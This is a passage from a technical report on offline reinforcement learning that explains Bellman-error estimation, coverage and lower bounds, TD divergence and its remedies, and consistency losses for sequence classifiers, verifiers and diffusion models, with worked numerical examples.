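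Determinism spared Fujimoto and colleagues an older problem. Leemon Baird proposed descending the gradient of the squared Bellman error in 1995 because, unlike TD with function approximation, it is sure to converge, if slowly. The difficulty is that the Bellman error contains an average over next states, whereas a log usually has a single next state for each visit. Squaring the TD error from that one sample gives the wrong quantity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves the exact relation, here in this report's notation:

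average squared TD error = (Bellman error)² + γ² × variance of V(s′)

The variance depends on V, unlike the label noise in ordinary regression, which is constant and therefore harmless. Training can reduce the variance by giving the possible next states similar values. This is why the full gradient moved B and C to 0.75 and 0.25 in the earlier example, where A leads to either with equal probability. With the true values of 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the squared TD error at A is 0.25, all of it variance. Moving B and C to 0.75 and 0.25 reduces that error to 0.0625.

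Baird's remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action and multiply the two TD errors. With the true values, each TD error at A is +0.5 or −0.5 at random, so the product averages zero, which is the correct squared Bellman error. The difficulty is called double sampling because the remedy needs two samples. Drawing both requires a simulator, or some other way to return to exactly the same state, which a log of patients or customers doesn't provide.

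Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a correction that works with logged data. A second function learns to predict the target r + γV(s′), and the learner subtracts that function's squared error from the squared error of V. At A, the best prediction of the target is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25, so the difference for the true values is zero. The second function must be able to represent the Bellman update of every candidate V, a strong condition called Bellman completeness. The learner also has to train the two functions against each other, since improving the second raises the first's loss. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) formulates the method with function classes such as neural networks for both. Jiang and Xie caution that with neural networks it is less clear whether the optimisation is tractable.

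*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) multiplies each TD error by a weight h(s, a) from another function, the critic, and averages the products. Because the TD errors are not squared, one next state per visit is enough. The true values give zero for every choice of weights, and a sufficiently rich set of critics will detect any Bellman error on the data. The paper cites Fujimoto and colleagues' criticism as another reason to drop the squared error. But no choice of weights can help with missing transitions. For the values 0.81c, 0.9c and c, every TD error in the log is zero, so every weighted average is zero.

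Language models are a special case because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same next text, which makes the variance term zero. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trains on a loss that measures consistency over a whole generated answer instead of one step at a time. It reports that this avoids double sampling with one answer per prompt and no separate critic network. The zero variance term probably explains part of that result.

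### Why data may not determine the Bellman error

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto prove in their textbook that in some environments, no amount of data is enough to determine the Bellman error. This is a stronger limitation than the double-sampling problem. To see why, suppose that A in the example with A, B and C is really two states, A1 and A2, which look identical to the network. Each episode starts in one of them at random, and A1 always leads to B while A2 always leads to C. The log looks exactly as it did when A was one state with a random outcome.

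If A is a single state, the values 0.5, 1 and 0 have no Bellman error. If A is really two states, A1 and A2, the same values have a Bellman error of magnitude 0.5 at each, and the flattened values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 minimise the squared Bellman error instead. The data don't show which case holds, so a learner can't determine from them which values minimise the Bellman error.

The value error also depends on the hidden difference, since a value of 0.5 is correct if A is one state but wrong for both A1 and A2. But the best values the network can represent are 0.5, 1 and 0 in both worlds. *Commit to the Bit* (2026), which restates Sutton and Barto's result, defines a "value risk" and a "Bellman risk" that the data determine, and proves that the value risk has the same minimiser as the value error. Sutton and Barto's result means that when a network has imperfect inputs, as nearly every network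 does, its observations may not determine which values minimise the Bellman error.

### Measuring coverage

The sum formula shows what a good dataset needs. The value error depends on the Bellman errors where the policy goes, and the learner can only measure them where the data are. The concentrability coefficient measures the mismatch. Let d(s, a) be the share of the policy's discounted visits that go to state s and action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the data. Then

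C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions

Suppose, ignoring the discount, that a policy spends a third of its steps in each state of the chain. C is 1 if the data are also split evenly among the states, about 17 if only 2% of the data come from s3, and infinite if none do.

Jiang and Xie show how the guarantee depends on C. The error in the policy's overall value is 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the policy's visits, and that average is at most the root mean square over the same visits. This root mean square is at most √C times the one on the data. With γ = 0.99 and C = 16, the total factor is 100 × 4 = 400, so a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.001 on the data guarantees that the overall value is off by at most 0.4.

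This is a much milder requirement than having logs of the policy's complete behaviour. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state with two actions, where the data come from random choices and the policy always takes the first action. Only about one log in a million takes the first action 20 times in a row, so a method that reweights whole trajectories gets almost nothing from the data. But half of the individual steps take the first action, so C is only 2.

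The guarantee assumes that the learner can find a function with a small Bellman error, which requires assumptions about the function class, the set of functions the learner considers. The weakest natural assumption is realizability, which means that the class contains the true value function. In ordinary supervised learning, realizability and good data are enough. Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and a bounded C are not enough for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset.

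### What no algorithm can do with realizability alone

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a related result with a different measure of coverage. They assume that every policy's value function is a weighted sum of d known features and that the data cover all d feature directions as evenly as possible. In supervised learning, these conditions would give accurate predictions everywhere. But in some deterministic environment with H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

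The construction has, at each step, d/2 ordinary states and one special state that never appears in the data. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states, scaled so that its value is √(d/2) times theirs. The first action in an ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so this factor compounds at every step.

For d = 20 and H = 10, the policy's value is 1 if the average reward in the last ordinary states is 0.00001, and 0 if that average is zero. Each reward there is randomly +1 or −1, so detecting an average that small takes on the order of 10 billion samples.

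Suppose the true average reward is 0.00001 and a function is zero everywhere. Its Bellman error is 0.00001 on the last step's data and zero on all other data, but its value error at the start is 1. The concentrability coefficient is infinite here because the policy visits the special states, which are missing from the data. Wang and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if the data are close enough to the policy's visits, or if the features satisfy a form of Bellman completeness.

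Their result left Chen and Jiang's conjecture open, since poor coverage could still be to blame. Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) settled it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. (Wang's co-author is Dean Foster.) In their environments C is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner chooses between only two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right for all policies. Even so, unless the number of samples grows at least as the cube root of the number of states, any algorithm's policy can fall short of the best by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ).

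The proof relies on two kinds of world that look alike in the data. The agent first chooses between a safe option of known value and a gamble that leads to one of many middle states. Each middle state is either "planted" or "unplanted", and the gamble leads only to planted ones. From there the agent moves to an end state, X, Y or Z, and collects that state's reward forever.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
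|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X, which pays 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average reward per step after any middle state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Middle-state data leading to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

All other moves lead to Y, which gives no reward. The safe option's reward is between the gamble's average rewards in the two worlds, so the agent should gamble only in world 2. The data include all the middle states equally often but contain no rewards from Z. The missing rewards do not raise C, because no policy can reach Z from the start.

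In world 2, the value function that is correct for world 1 has a Bellman error of −1/4 at planted states and +1/12 at unplanted ones, up to a common factor. There are three times as many unplanted states, so the average error is zero. Since the function gives every middle state the same value, one next state per visit cannot reveal the error. Two visits to the same middle state would help, but with enough states almost none appears twice in the log. Here the double-sampling problem limits every algorithm, whereas before it was a flaw in one loss. Foster and colleagues note that if the transitions are deterministic, a known method based on Bellman error succeeds under realizability and bounded C.

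Real logs arguably wouldn't be full of states that the agent can't reach, so Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data that come from a mixture of policies. The number of samples must then grow either with the number of states, at nearly the same cube-root rate, or exponentially in C or in the effective horizon. They left open whether logs of complete trajectories, rather than separate transitions, would help.

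For evaluating a policy, the answer is no. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the number of samples needed can still grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the data are complete trajectories from a single policy, C grows only polynomially, and the class contains the evaluated policy's value function. They also identify a better measure of coverage, which is C computed after merging states that no function in the class distinguishes. A learner that has visited each of two such states once can do no better than treat them as one. In the worlds above, the merged middle state leads to Z with probability 3/8, and the data contain nothing from Z, so the merged coefficient is infinite. In one of their examples, C grows as H³ while the merged coefficient grows exponentially in H.

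Merging also limits what a correction after training can do. *Bellman Calibration for $V$-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts a trained value function so that its Bellman errors average zero among states with the same predicted value. World 1's function already meets this condition on world 2's data. According to the paper, calibration cannot recover information lost when a state is reduced to its predicted value.

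Complete trajectories do help under a stronger assumption about the functions. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that every policy's values are linear in known features, not only those of the policy under evaluation. They prove that if C is bounded for all policies, a number of trajectories polynomial in d, H and C is enough to find a near-optimal policy, however many states there are. Separate transitions are not enough under the same conditions, because the method has to skip certain states, which requires knowing what came after them.

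*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that when the data cover only some policies, Bellman completeness and a function class containing the optimal Q-function do not suffice for learning with general function classes. Earlier work had shown that they do for linear classes. Some cases remain open. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes one in which every policy's values lie in the class, and the data are trajectories from a policy and cover just one good policy. No theorem shows whether these conditions are enough for learning, but the tutorial's author suspects that they are.

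## How approximation breaks or removes the consistent solution

Approximation can make values inconsistent with one another even when the learner knows every reward and transition. Because a network computes all its values from the same weights, there may be no setting of the weights that satisfies every Bellman equation at once.

Suppose we approximate each state's value in the three-state chain as a + b × its position, which gives two weights for three states. The true values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 rise by 0.09 and then by 0.1, so no line passes through all of them. These values are the only solution to the Bellman equation, so no choice of a and b satisfies it at every state.

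### The projected Bellman equation

The usual response, which *Regularized Q-learning* (2022) describes, is to ask for less. The learner applies the Bellman operator T and then replaces the result with the closest function that the approximator can express. This second step is a projection, written Π. A function solves the projected Bellman equation if the two steps together return it unchanged:

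V = Π T V

"Closest" means having the smallest mean squared difference, with each state weighted by its share of the data, so the solution depends on the data as well as on the problem.

If an approximator has a single weight and gives every state of the chain the same value w, the Bellman targets for s1, s2 and s3 are 0.9w, 0.9w and 1. When the three states are equally common, the constant closest to these targets is their average, (1.8w + 1)/3, which equals w when w is about 0.833. Monte Carlo learning would instead find 0.903, the average of the true values and the constant closest to them. The projected solution is lower because the target for s2 uses w as the value of s3, and w is below that state's true value of 1.

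### Two states and one weight

In the chain, approximation makes the solution less accurate. It can also make the solution unreachable. Suppose one state has the value w and the next has the value 2w, where w is the only weight. The reward is zero, and the data contain only the move from the first state to the second. The TD error is 2γw − w, and the gradient of the first state's value is 1, so each update gives

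w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.098, so after 100 updates the estimate is about 11,500 times its starting value. The weight w = 0 gives the true value, zero, and satisfies the Bellman equation, but learning moves away from it from any other starting point. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

The gap between the first state's value and its target widens because the function approximator generalises between the two states. Raising the first state's value by 1 raises the second's by 2, which raises the target by 1.98.

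This failure comes from combining bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the deadly triad. Removing any one of them stops the growth here. With a table, the first state's estimate converges to 0.99 times the second's. With Monte Carlo targets, the first state's target is the actual outcome, zero, so w shrinks by 10% per update. On-policy data also includes the transition out of the second state. If the episode ends there without reward, that update multiplies w by 1 − 4α = 0.6, and the two updates together multiply it by 0.66.

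Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, say the general reason why on-policy learning is stable is that a high estimate must eventually lead to a high reward, or later updates bring it down. Off-policy data can leave out the steps where that correction would happen.

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that TD can diverge even when the approximator can represent the correct values. In the textbook's version there are six upper states and one lower state, all rewards are zero, and the policy under evaluation always moves to the lower state. The data come from a policy that usually jumps to a random upper state, so all seven states are equally common. Each upper state's value is twice its own weight plus a shared weight, and the lower state's value is its own weight plus twice the shared one. With eight weights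 for seven states, the approximator can express any values, including the correct zeros. TD still diverges for every positive step size, even when it uses exact averages in place of samples. If only the shared weight is nonzero, each upper state and the lower state form the w and 2w example, so updates at six states move the shared weight away from zero and updates at only one state move it back.

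### Why on-policy data restore the guarantee

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD converges with probability 1 when the data come from a single endless run of the policy under evaluation. They measured the distance between two functions by the root-mean-square gap, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, rather than by the largest gap, which earlier proofs used.

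Suppose states are weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run. The next state then has the same distribution as the current one, so averaging the difference between two value functions over next states cannot increase its root-mean-square size. A Bellman step does this averaging and multiplies by the discount γ, so the difference becomes at most γ times as large. Projection with the same weights cannot increase it. The two steps together are therefore a γ-contraction and have exactly one fixed point.

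In the w and 2w example, all the training weight is on the first state, but its Bellman target uses the value of the second. Two functions that differ by 1 at the first state differ by 2 at the second, so the Bellman step multiplies their gap at the first state by 2γ. When γ is above 0.5, this factor exceeds 1 and the update diverges.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also bound the error of the solution. It is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the error of the best function in the class, where γ is the discount and λ is the parameter in TD(λ). At a discount of 0.99, this factor is 100 for TD(0) and 1 for λ = 1. In the chain, the solution 0.833 has a root-mean-square error of 0.105, compared with 0.078 for the best constant. The ratio is 1.35, well below the bound of 10. The guarantee requires both on-policy sampling and a linear approximator, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave counterexamples for off-policy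 sampling and for nonlinear approximators.

### Solutions that are wrong, missing or multiple

Sutton and colleagues give a complete off-policy version of the two-state example. The agent can move left or right, and moving right always puts it in the second state. The policy being evaluated always moves right, but the data come from random moves, and γ is 0.9. With w = 10 and a step size of 0.1, a move right from the first state adds 1.6 to w, and a move right from the second subtracts 0.8. These two moves are equally common, so w grows.

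We can vary this example to see how the data affect the solution. Let p be the first state's share of the data, and choose rewards of −0.79 and 0.2 for going right from the first and second states. The true values are then 1.01 and 2, and w = 1 is almost perfect. Setting the average update to zero gives

w = 1 + 0.01p / (0.4 − 1.2p)

| First state's share of the data | Solution w | Does TD reach it? |
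|---|---|---|
| 0 (the policy's own long-run share) | 1 | Yes |
| 0.33 | 1.825 | Yes, slowly |
| 1/3 | None | No |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | No, it diverges |

At a share of 0.33, TD converges to values of 1.825 and 3.65, although the approximator can represent values within 0.01 of the true ones. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) states more generally that the off-policy fixed point can be arbitrarily inaccurate even when the function class contains a good approximation.

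Q-learning adds a complication, because its target changes whenever the greedy action changes. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, study an example with one weight, two actions and non-negative features. Their agent minimises costs, so the greedy action is the one with the lower Q-value, and it depends only on the weight's sign. For data from a fixed policy, the graph of the average update against the weight is two straight lines that meet where the weight is zero. Suppose the graph rises to that point and falls after it. If the peak is above the horizontal axis, the graph crosses the axis twice, so the projected equation has two solutions. If the peak is below the axis, there is no solution. Learning is unstable in both cases.

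Gathering data with a policy that mostly follows the current Q-values can keep the weights bounded and guarantee at least one solution. But Mehta and Meyn construct a two-weight example that has two solutions even though the features can express the true Q-function exactly. Of ten runs from the same starting weights, nine converged to one solution and the tenth approached the other.

### Stabilising the update

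Gradient-TD methods go back to descending a genuine loss. The loss is the projected Bellman error, the distance between V and ΠTV, and a second set of weights estimates the part of the TD error that the features can predict. In the w and 2w example that estimate settles at 0.98w, and the update to w becomes

w ← w − α × 0.98 × 0.98w

This shrinks w by about 10% per update at a step size of 0.1. Because the second set of weights averages over many visits, the method also avoids the double-sampling problem. Sutton and colleagues note one drawback, a second step size that has to suit the problem. The method also has the same solution as TD. With equal shares of the two states, gradient-TD reaches 0.975 where TD diverges, but with a share of 0.33 it converges to the same poor 1.825.

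Emphatic TD, proposed by Sutton and colleagues, reweights the states, which also moves the solution. It gives each state a weight equal to the discounted number of visits the evaluated policy would make if it started from the states in the data. When the two states have equal shares of the data, their weights are 0.5 and 9.5, so the first state's effective share falls to 0.05 and the solution is about 1.001. The weights are computed from products of probability ratios, which make the updates noisier, though discounting limits this effect.

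A target network delays divergence without preventing it. In the w and 2w example, each full regression onto a frozen target multiplies w by 1.98. If the target network refreshes every 1,000 updates, w takes 14 refreshes, or 14,000 updates, to grow ten-thousandfold, compared with about 100 updates without a target network. Because the frozen targets are out of date, they also slow learning when the values would have been stable without them. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, give this loss of sample efficiency as their reason for not using a target network.

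Penalising large weights can always make TD stable, but it may move the solution a long way. In the two-state example with equal shares, changing the first reward to −0.8 makes the true values exactly 1 and 2. The average update is then −0.2 + 0.2w, and TD diverges from the correct w = 1. Subtracting a penalty of w changes the update to −0.2 − 0.8w, which is stable but settles at w = −0.25. The learned values are then −0.25 and −0.5, both with the wrong sign.

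### Layer normalisation

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, traced the same mechanism in neural networks trained on fixed datasets. They call it self-excitation: an update to one value raises its own target by more. They measure how far an update at one input moves the output at another, and for a single transition the test is

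γ × (effect on the next state's value) − (effect on the current state's value)

For w and 2w this is 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, the same number that drove the growth. For a whole dataset, the measure is the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix, and training diverges if that eigenvalue is positive. In one run, a line fitted to the inverse of the Q-values between steps 450 and 500 predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network collapsed at that step.

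The large effects came from how standard networks extrapolate. In a two-layer network with ReLU activations, which pass positive inputs and zero out negative ones, a small change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Such a network becomes linear far from the origin, so the effect grows with distance. The highest Q-values therefore tend to be at the edge of the action range, and the maximum in the Q-learning target selects them.

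Layer normalisation rescales a hidden layer's activations, separately for each input, to zero mean and a fixed spread. In the same experiment, it made the effect of an update largest at the updated point and weaker with distance. Yue and colleagues then trained on 1% of the transitions from nine simulated-locomotion datasets. Normalisation raised the total score across the nine from 50 to 300 for CQL, a method that deliberately lowers its value estimates, and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. It made little difference on the full datasets. Weight decay and dropout did not control the divergence.

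Gallici and colleagues prove that layer normalisation and a penalty on the final layer's weights can stabilise the temporal-difference update in a sufficiently wide network. For a single weight, let a be the current state's feature and b the next state's. The update is stable on average if γab − a² is negative. With a = 1, b = 2 and a discount of 0.99, it is 0.98, so the update is unstable. Layer normalisation limits the size of the features to 1 for every input, whatever the data distribution. The expression is then largest at b = 1 and a = γ/2, where it equals γ²/4, or about 0.245 at the same discount. A penalty slightly above that amount makes the total negative. Nonlinearity can also cause instability, but this effect fades as the network gets wider, so the theorem holds only above some unspecified width.

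In their experiments, normalisation and a small penalty together stabilised Baird's counterexample, with normalisation accounting for most of the effect. No other environment needed the penalty. Their algorithm, PQN, is Q-learning with normalisation and many parallel environments, but without a target network or a large store of past data. It reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. With 100 million extra frames, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex Q-learning system, in about a fiftieth of the computing time.

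The proof covers only convergence, and as Gallici and colleagues point out, a TD fixed point can still have a large value error. On a ten-game Atari subset, PQN did best at λ = 0.65, clearly better than at λ = 0, which uses only one-step consistency. Longer returns containing more real rewards therefore still helped a stable network. Yue and colleagues' result also suggests that a network whose updates have only local effects learns less about distant states from each update.

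### Targets that no single policy can reach

The remedies so far do not change the Q-learning target. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) argues that the target itself can be at fault when the approximator limits which policies are possible.

Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state the agent can go on or quit. Going on leads to the next state, and from state 4 it pays 2 and ends the episode. Quitting ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4. The Q-function has two weights, u and v:

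| State | Q for quitting | Q for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | 0.8u |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8u |
| 3 | 0 | −u |
| 4 | v | −u |

Going on every time earns 2, but no weights produce that policy, because going on in state 2 requires a positive u and going on in state 3 requires a negative u. The best policy that weights can produce quits in state 1 and goes on if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights u = −2 and v = 0.5 produce it.

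Suppose Q-learning starts from those weights. State 3 has a value of 2, so the target for going on in state 2 is also 2, while the current estimate is −1.6. The update raises u toward zero. This is sensible on its own, because state 3 is worth 2 to an agent that goes on from there. But for an agent with these weights to go on in state 2, u must be positive, and the agent would then quit in state 3. Raising u also lowers the estimates for going on in states 3 and 4, which were correct.

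When the agent explores by acting at random half the time, the opposing updates settle at about u = −0.235 and v = 0.279. In state 4, the estimated value is 0.235 for going on and 0.279 for quitting, so the agent quits and earns 0.3 instead of 0.5. Lu and colleagues call this delusional bias, because the target combines choices that no single policy in the class can make. Q-learning finds the 0.5 policy when the inconsistent backups are left out.

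The policy-consistent backup can keep several values for each state and action. It stores each value with the set of weights for which the greedy policy makes the choices that lead to it. The backup uses every stored value of the next state, not just the maximum, and intersects that value's set of weights with the set for which the current action is greedy. If no weights remain, it drops the value. For example, the value of 2 at state 3 requires a negative u, which is incompatible with going on in state 2, so the backup drops it there. Quitting in state 1 keeps two values, 0.5 for weights where −u exceeds v and 0.3 otherwise. The method picks the highest value only at the start state, and any weights from that value's set give the best policy.

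On a 4×4 grid with four random features, standard methods produced policies with zero value in nine of ten trials. On a 5×5 grid with five features, they did so in all ten. The policy-consistent methods came close to the best possible value. Lu and colleagues expect their method to produce larger Bellman errors than standard ones in many cases, because it excludes targets that a standard learner would try to fit.

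The backup takes a lot of computation because it repeatedly checks whether any weights produce a given set of choices. For linear functions, this means solving a system of linear inequalities, which is fast. For neural networks it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The number of stored sets grows polynomially with the number of states, but the exponent depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many choices the function class can make independently. Lu and colleagues suggest shortcuts, such as making the choices in each training batch consistent with one another, but these no longer guarantee the result. Every network of fixed size has some combinations of choices it cannot make, but Lu and colleagues left open how often this harms large networks in practice.

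### Adding order and symmetry to the loss

Another approach adds requirements on the values to the TD loss. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Fang and Lan, 2026) introduces geometric coherence regularised reinforcement learning (GCR-RL), whose loss is the usual TD loss plus three weighted terms.

The first term encourages symmetry. In a mirrored maze, for example, going left should have the same value as going right in the original. The method learns such transformations and how each one relabels the actions, then penalises Q-values that differ between a state and its transformed version. The other two terms concern the ordering of states by value. From the TD errors in a batch, the method collects pairs in which one state should be worth at least as much as another. It adds the pairs in order of confidence and skips any that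 would create a cycle. One term rewards keeping high-confidence pairs, and the other penalises values that violate the resulting order. A second version of the method imposes the symmetry and order as constraints on each update instead of as penalties.

If the environment has the symmetry, the optimal Q-function has it too, so the first term does not exclude the correct answer. A wrongly learned symmetry would exclude it. The order terms constrain the values much less than the Bellman equation does, because any increasing sequence, such as 1.62, 1.8 and 2, puts the states of the chain in the same order as 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A function that gives each state one number cannot contain a cycle, so skipping cycles cleans up noisy training signals but does not make the values more coherent.

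Zhang and colleagues measured the area under the learning curve, the steps needed to reach a score threshold, the final return and its spread across random seeds. They also claim lower Bellman errors in their introduction, but all of these metrics are computed from returns. Their method had a higher final return than Rainbow and the image-based method DrQ-v2 in every environment they tabulated. On the Atari game Asterix, it scored 368, compared with 162 for Rainbow and 249 for DrQ-v2.

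Some of the comparisons are weak evidence for GCR-RL. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, GCR-RL scored 322 and the two baselines scored below 10, less than random actions usually score. On Pong, Rainbow had more than twice GCR-RL's area under the learning curve despite a lower final return. In a chain built to contain misleading cycles, the setting closest to the method's purpose, GCR-RL's final return was 21.6 and Rainbow's was 20.7.

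## Consistency losses for classifiers, verifiers and generative models

This kind of training does not require rewards. Suppose a model reads a film review one word at a time and, after each word, predicts the probability that the review is positive. Of the reviews that begin with "A", say 60% continue with "touching", and 90% of those are positive. The other 40% continue with "dull", and 20% of those are positive. The correct probability after "A" is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If a model predicts 0.8 after "A", but 0.9 after "A touching" and 0.2 after "A dull", its predictions are inconsistent. We can detect this without labels if we know how often each word comes next.

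In general, the right prediction now is the average of the right predictions one step later:

p(y | s) = E[ p(y | s′) ]

In *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) use the term temporal-consistency condition for the requirement that the probability of class y given the text so far, s, equals the expected probability of y given s′, the text with one more word. This is a Bellman equation with no discount and no reward before the end, in which the value of a text is the probability that its eventual label is y.

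Individual predictions can still change sharply, because only the average change has to be zero. A fall from 0.62 to 0.2 on reading "dull" is correct. Maystre and colleagues write that any calibrated model should meet the condition, which is true if "calibrated" means matching the real frequencies given everything read so far. But meeting the condition does not make a model calibrated in this sense. A model that always predicts the overall share of positive reviews meets it at every word, yet cannot tell positive reviews from negative ones.

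### Replacing the label with the next prediction

The usual way to train such a classifier is to compare its prediction after every word with the final label. Maystre and colleagues call this direct cross-entropy. Early in a text the label is a noisy target, because it also depends on the words that follow.

The temporal-consistency loss uses the label only for the complete text. For every earlier prefix, the target is a frozen copy of the model's prediction one word later. The loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction. Over many texts that share a prefix, it is lowest when the prediction equals the average of the targets, as the consistency condition requires. After each round of training, the new model replaces the frozen copy, which therefore acts as a target network.

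A second version mixes in later predictions and the label, in the same way as TD(λ). For prefix t of a text with T words, the target is

zₜ = λᵀ⁻ᵗ × (label) + (1 − λ) × [ pₜ₊₁ + λ pₜ₊₂ + … + λᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ p_T ]

where pₜ₊₁ is the frozen copy's prediction one word later. Setting λ to 1 gives back direct cross-entropy, and setting it to 0 gives the pure temporal-consistency loss.

If the model is a table, we can write down where this training ends up. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another, R the probabilities of ending in each class, and P the current predictions. Each round computes

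P ← QP + R

In the review example, starting from 0.5 everywhere, the first round sets "touching" to 0.9 and "dull" to 0.2, and the second sets "A" to 0.62. Without a discount, the usual contraction argument fails, but the iteration still converges because sequences end. After k rounds, the initial guess affects only sequences still running after k steps, and their share falls to zero as k grows. Maystre and colleagues prove that their loss performs exactly this iteration on the transition frequencies in the data, and that the result approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. In the layered chain, the squared error with this loss is again lower than the direct method's by a factor that approaches the width of a layer.

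That result cannot explain gains on real text, where the state is the whole text so far, so sequences that diverge never reach the same state again. Any advantage there must come from how the network generalises between similar prefixes, and Maystre and colleagues accept that their theory no longer strictly applies.

### Results on text and on arithmetic answers

They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on four standard text-classification datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for direct cross-entropy and then for the λ version of the temporal-consistency loss.

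| Dataset | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED (medical abstracts) | 30.5 → 33.7 | 65.5 → 68.3 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| Newsgroups | 27.7 → 33.4 | 40.1 → 44.7 | 89.0 → 88.5 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 63.5 → 64.7 | 74.7 → 75.7 | 94.4 → 94.9 |
| AG News | 80.0 → 81.4 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 94.8 → 95.0 |

The consistency loss did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, mostly by a few points on short prefixes and by less than one point on full texts. It barely increased training time. The best λ for full texts was between 0.8 and 0.98, which gives the targets an average lookahead of roughly 5 to 50 tokens.

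On OHSUMED, Maystre and colleagues also trained models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Models trained with direct cross-entropy had to be about ten times larger to match those trained with the consistency loss, but this ratio comes from only one dataset and three model sizes. They had a limited compute budget and describe scaling beyond 1.3 billion parameters as an open question. Large pretrained models may already generalise well enough between prefixes to get much of the benefit of the consistency loss from labels alone.

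The same loss can train a verifier, a model that estimates whether a partial answer will end up correct. Maystre and colleagues sampled 32 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, for each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem and fine-tuned the same model to tell them apart after every token. After 8 tokens, the verifier ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one almost 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The verifier trained on final labels was clearly worse at that point.

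A verifier that is accurate on partial answers saves computation. Standard best-of-N writes N complete answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Maystre and colleagues instead began 2N answers, stopped after 10 tokens, finished only the half the verifier scored higher, and chose among those. With 150-token answers, this uses about 7% more tokens than best-of-N for the same N, but considers twice as many beginnings. It needed 23 to 33% fewer tokens than best-of-N to reach the same accuracy. Some of that saving comes from the stopping rule, which would also work, though less well, with a verifier trained directly on labels. The test covered only easy maths and a very small model.

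### Consistency models

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time, which takes many passes through the network. In *Consistency Models*, Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023) estimate that this takes 10 to 2,000 times as much compute as a generator that needs one pass. In a deterministic version of diffusion, each noise pattern follows one fixed path to one image. Song and colleagues trained a network f to map any point on such a path directly to the image at its end.

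All points on one path have the same correct output, so two points x and x′ on it, at noise levels t and t′, must satisfy

f(x, t) = f(x′, t′)

At the lowest noise level, ε, there is nothing left to remove, so the network must return its input:

f(x, ε) = x

Song and colleagues call this second equation the boundary condition. Without it, a network can satisfy the first equation by outputting the same grey square for every input, or by giving all the points on a path the same output, however wrong. The boundary condition rules out the grey square because the output at the lowest noise level must equal the clean image. The first equation then requires the same output one level up, and so on up to pure noise, just as the reward spread along the three-state chain. *Improving Consistency Models with Generator-Augmented Flows* (2024) states that the two conditions together are equivalent to mapping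 every point to the end of its path.

They enforce the boundary condition through the network's architecture and not through a loss:

f(x, t) = c_skip(t) × x + c_out(t) × F(x, t)

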